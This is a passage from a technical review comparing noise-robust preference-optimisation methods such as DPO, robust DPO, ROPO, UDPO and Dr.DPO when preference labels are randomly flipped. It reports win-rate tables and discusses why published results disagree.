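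| | Llama-2, TL;DR | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | ROPO, 79.2 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2, HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | Sigmoid loss, 82.1 |
| | Llama-3.2, UltraFeedback | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | Sigmoid loss, 60.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2, HH-RLHF | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | UDPO, 85.7 |
| | Llama-3.2, TL;DR | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | Dr.DPO, 82.9 |
| | Qwen-3, HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 59.3 | 68.1 | UDPO, 73.2 |
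| | Qwen-3, TL;DR | 54.5 | 51.9 | 70.2 | UDPO, 71.5 |

UDPO has two versions, with and without the constant that restores the size of the gradient, and the figures are for the better one. Absolute win rates cannot be compared across tests because the opponents differ. Liang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the opponent for policies trained on UltraFeedback and Alpaca, and the summaries that people had preferred as the opponent for policies trained on TL;DR. Nishimori and colleagues used a reference response, and Wang and colleagues used the supervised model that training started from.

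Label smoothing beats DPO in seven of the twelve rows and loses in five, so it has no consistent benefit. Flipped labels only partly explain its worst result, with Mistral on UltraFeedback, because it also scored 14 points below DPO there without added noise. Robust DPO beats DPO in eleven rows, by 0.1 to 21.2 points.

### The sigmoid loss on a language model

Nishimori and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. These are the win rates (%) on UltraFeedback.

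| Method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 62.9 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Ramp loss | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The researchers set the rate for smoothing and robust DPO to the share of labels they had flipped. In the first column that share is zero, which reduces both methods to DPO, so the first three rows show the same algorithm. Their scores in that column differ by only 0.2 points, but the random variation could be larger, because the three runs may have shared a training seed.

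With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss still scores slightly higher than DPO does with none flipped. Its lead over DPO grows from 3.0 points with no flipped labels to 5.2 with 40% flipped, so more than half of the final lead doesn't depend on the flipping. UltraFeedback's original labels also contain errors, which could explain the initial lead, but so could any other difference in how the two losses train a policy.

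The results on HH-RLHF are weaker. The sigmoid loss beats DPO by 1.3 points without flips and by 2.5 with 40% of labels flipped. The ramp loss, which is also symmetric, beats DPO by 3.3 points at 20% but only 0.1 at 40%. Symmetry keeps the minimum of the expected loss in place, but evidently doesn't guarantee that one pass over 20,000 noisy comparisons gets near that minimum.

### The parts of ROPO

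ROPO combines a mixed logistic and sigmoid loss, a filter that discards the comparisons with the largest losses, and a step that replaces the discarded comparisons. Liang and colleagues added these components one at a time with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Training | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
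| Loss, filter and replacement | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40% flips, the loss adds 3.7 points, the filter adds 1.7 and the replacement step subtracts 0.4. The loss also adds the most at 20%, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that the filter is the most effective part. Without flips, the loss seems to lower the score, but that comparison is unreliable because the researchers didn't train their own DPO model. Their DPO score of 90.6 is the published score of another model, Zephyr-7B-β.

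The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Full ROPO's 5-point lead at 40% flips is almost three standard errors of the difference. The gains from the filter and the replacement step are too small to distinguish from chance.

The filter gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 80% of the number of comparisons. The total loss is lowest when the fifth of comparisons with the largest losses get a weight of 0 and the rest get a weight of 1. If 40% of the labels are wrong, even a filter that discards only wrong labels leaves 25% of the remaining labels wrong. If 60% of the discarded labels are wrong, as Liang and colleagues measured on TL;DR, the rate falls only to 35%. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, the smaller dataset still carries about 1.8 times as much information as the full one.

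ROPO replaces a discarded comparison by sampling three new responses to the prompt from the policy. It pairs each new response with each of the two originals, labels the original as better in all six pairs, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. These labels are guesses, and they should become less accurate as the policy improves. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred the final policy's summaries to the dataset's chosen summaries about three-quarters of the time.

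Nishimori and colleagues independently tested ROPO's loss without the method's other two parts. With 40% of labels flipped, it beat DPO by 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.6 on HH-RLHF. The pure sigmoid loss beat ROPO's loss by a further 2.3 and 0.9 points, so the logistic part of ROPO's mixture seems to hurt performance when labels are very noisy.

ROPO's leads are largest on TL;DR, where no published breakdown separates the effects of its parts. Longer training explains some of them. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after the first pass over the data to 48.6% after the third, as one would expect if it was memorising wrong labels. Over the same passes, its win rate under ROPO rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

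### UDPO and Dr.DPO

Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of every method they compared. Averaged over HH-RLHF and TL;DR and over the three noise levels, the win rates (%) were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Label smoothing | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Robust DPO | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 |
| UDPO, rescaled | 86.3 | 79.6 |

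Dr.DPO, also a baseline in GAPO's length-dependent tests, replaces the average loss over a batch with −β′ times the logarithm of the average of e^(−ℓ/β′), where ℓ is the DPO loss of one comparison and β′ is a setting. This gives comparisons with large losses less influence. For the DPO loss, e^(−ℓ) is σ(u), the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. At β′ = 1, Dr.DPO therefore minimises −log of the average σ(u), which is lowest exactly where the average sigmoid loss is lowest. Of the methods in these tests, Dr.DPO is the closest to a symmetric loss, and it performs well. It has the highest score with Llama on TL;DR at 40% flips, 4.7 points above UDPO.

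UDPO leads Dr.DPO on Llama by an average of only 0.6 points, or 1.0 for the rescaled version, and the table of individual results suggests that differences this small mean little. IPO's win rate on HH-RLHF rose from 85.6% to 89.3% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels. Random flips add no information, so the 3.7-point rise must come from the training run, the tuning or the judge. The larger gaps, such as those between DPO and the four strongest methods, are much harder to explain this way.

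Results for RE-PO, another method from 2026, depended on who ran the test. Its gains over DPO disappeared when the PLC-DPO researchers tried it.

### Why robust DPO wins in some tests and ties in others

When Llama-3.2-3B is trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO beats DPO by 14.6 points in one paper and by 0.1 in another. The papers used different judges and opponents, and one used the instruction-tuned version of the model, but a gap this wide still needs an explanation.

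Wrong labels already in the data can't explain a tie between robust DPO and DPO. They do mean that the total flip rate must have been higher than the injected rate, which is the one Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, for example, flipping 40% of all labels gives a total rate of 45%. But correcting at the injected rate makes the expected loss equal to the DPO loss on the dataset before the injection, existing errors included, so robust DPO should approach the score that DPO gets without injected flips. For a 90% preference and a total rate of 45%, correcting at 40% is incomplete but still raises the target margin from 0.16 to 0.85.

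A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. At 40% flips, 20,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 800 clean ones, and an unbiased loss can't restore the lost information. The comparisons in the film-review test were equivalent to only 400 clean ones, but positive sentiment is easy to learn. Scarce data may also affect the corrected loss more than other losses because it has no lower limit. However, the sigmoid loss reached 60.7% on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, so they still contained enough information to train a better policy than robust DPO did.

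Short training could produce a tie between DPO and robust DPO by keeping all the margins small. At 40% flips and a margin of zero, robust DPO gives each comparison five times the weight that DPO does. But language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients and so would mostly cancel a constant factor of five. The two methods' updates diverge only when margins grow. At a margin of 1 towards the recorded label, DPO's weight has fallen to 54% of its starting value and robust DPO's to 91%.

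Two facts count against this explanation. Nishimori and colleagues trained on 20,000 comparisons, more than the 16,000 in the film-review test, where robust DPO was ahead after 3,200. The sigmoid loss, like robust DPO's, is also nearly proportional to DPO's near a margin of zero, so it should have tied as well if the margins had stayed small, but it led by 5.2 points.

It is also unclear which loss the experiment used. The appendix of the SymPO paper prints robust DPO's formula with the wrong sign on its second term, adding the reversed-label loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the formula a rescaled version of label smoothing. If the code used this formula, the comparison didn't test robust DPO. But the same list prints label smoothing with its two weights exchanged. At a rate of zero, that formula would train the policy to prefer the rejected response, yet the policy scored the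 same as DPO. So at least one of the printed formulas isn't what the researchers ran, and both may be misprints.

Tuning is the most likely cause of the rest. Nishimori and colleagues fixed β and the learning rate, while Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method. Liang and colleagues did something in between. They chose β and the learning rate on data without added flips, kept them for the noisy data, and retuned only the assumed flip rates of robust DPO and label smoothing at each noise level. Their results also fall between those of the other two papers. On average, robust DPO trails DPO by 1.9 points without added flips, leads by 1.2 at 20%, and leads by 3.7 at 40%. A working correction should produce this pattern, although the paper concludes that robust DPO doesn't reliably reduce the effect of noise.

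### Better ranking or a longer step

Even where robust DPO does clearly better, the reason may not be that it has undone the flips. Wang and colleagues tested the same correction on reward models, which they used to pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model. This selection depends only on the order of the rewards.

| Average gain from the unbiased correction (points) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
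|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best of 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| DPO policy | 13.3 | 8.6 |

The correction barely improves the ranking of responses but greatly improves the policy. The earlier theory predicts roughly this result, because uniform flips mostly shrink margins and the correction enlarges them again. In DPO, a larger margin means a policy further from its starting point. The win rate against that starting point rewards the extra distance without subtracting a KL penalty.

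The IPO results also suggest that robust DPO's advantage over DPO may come largely from moving the policy further from the reference model. IPO's loss contains no flip rate, but lowering its β has exactly the same effect on the target as correcting for the flips. Tuned IPO closes about three quarters of the gap between DPO and robust DPO on both models. A useful test would be to run DPO at several much smaller values of β and plot the results against each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If robust DPO still did better at the same divergence, the distance moved would not fully explain its advantage.

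UDPO seems to improve the ranking. Its version for reward models beats the ordinary loss by 3.9 points on Llama and 6.2 on Qwen in the same best-of-20 test. Forward correction reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model, but the unbiased correction doesn't. This may be why only forward correction helps when ranking is all that matters.

### Tests without added flips

A few experiments use datasets with only the annotators' own errors. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and set robust DPO's assumed flip rate to 0.1. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 large, but the gaps were smaller.

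The largest models in any of these papers are the two 8-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. The win rates (%) against the starting model were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| Label smoothing | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| Robust DPO | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| IPO | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| UDPO | 74.3 | 60.6 |

Dr.DPO, one of the strongest methods under random flips, is within half a point of DPO here. IPO does about as well as robust DPO, though it has no mechanism for identifying or correcting errors. If the gains came from handling wrong labels, Dr.DPO would probably show them too. They seem more likely to come from a longer step, at least for robust DPO.

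Results for reward models trained on the same data are less consistent. The unbiased correction lowered the best-of-20 win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% on Llama but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% on Qwen. URM, the reward-model counterpart of UDPO, improved both win rates, to 72.5% on Llama and 64.6% on Qwen.

Because nobody knows the true labels in these datasets, researchers can't trace a higher win rate to the correction of any particular error, so they flip some labels deliberately.

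### What random flips leave out

Most of the methods tested were derived by assuming uniform noise, and random flips satisfy that assumption exactly. Real labeling errors often depend on the responses. In the GAPO tests, flipping 10% of labels according to length reduced DPO's accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. In the FA-DPO experiments, Robust DPO fell below chance when 40% of the labels were flipped according to a rule. A good result under random flips is therefore weak evidence that a method will help with an annotator who prefers long answers.

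AI judges also make errors. If a judge reverses 15% of its verdicts at random, a recorded lead of 5 points corresponds to a true lead of about 7, and the order of the methods doesn't change. A judge biased towards a certain style is a bigger problem, because a policy can score higher by moving further towards that style. The risk is greatest for the policies trained on UltraFeedback, where OpenAI models supplied both the labels and the verdicts. The film-review test avoids judge error only by defining quality as the classifier's score.

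The models have between about 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and it isn't clear whether larger models would handle flipped labels better or worse. Im and Li found that an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model tolerated random flips better than a 3-billion-parameter one. But a larger model might also memorise individual wrong labels in fewer passes, or learn an annotator's systematic mistakes more exactly. Tests with random flips can't detect whether a model of any size learns systematic mistakes.
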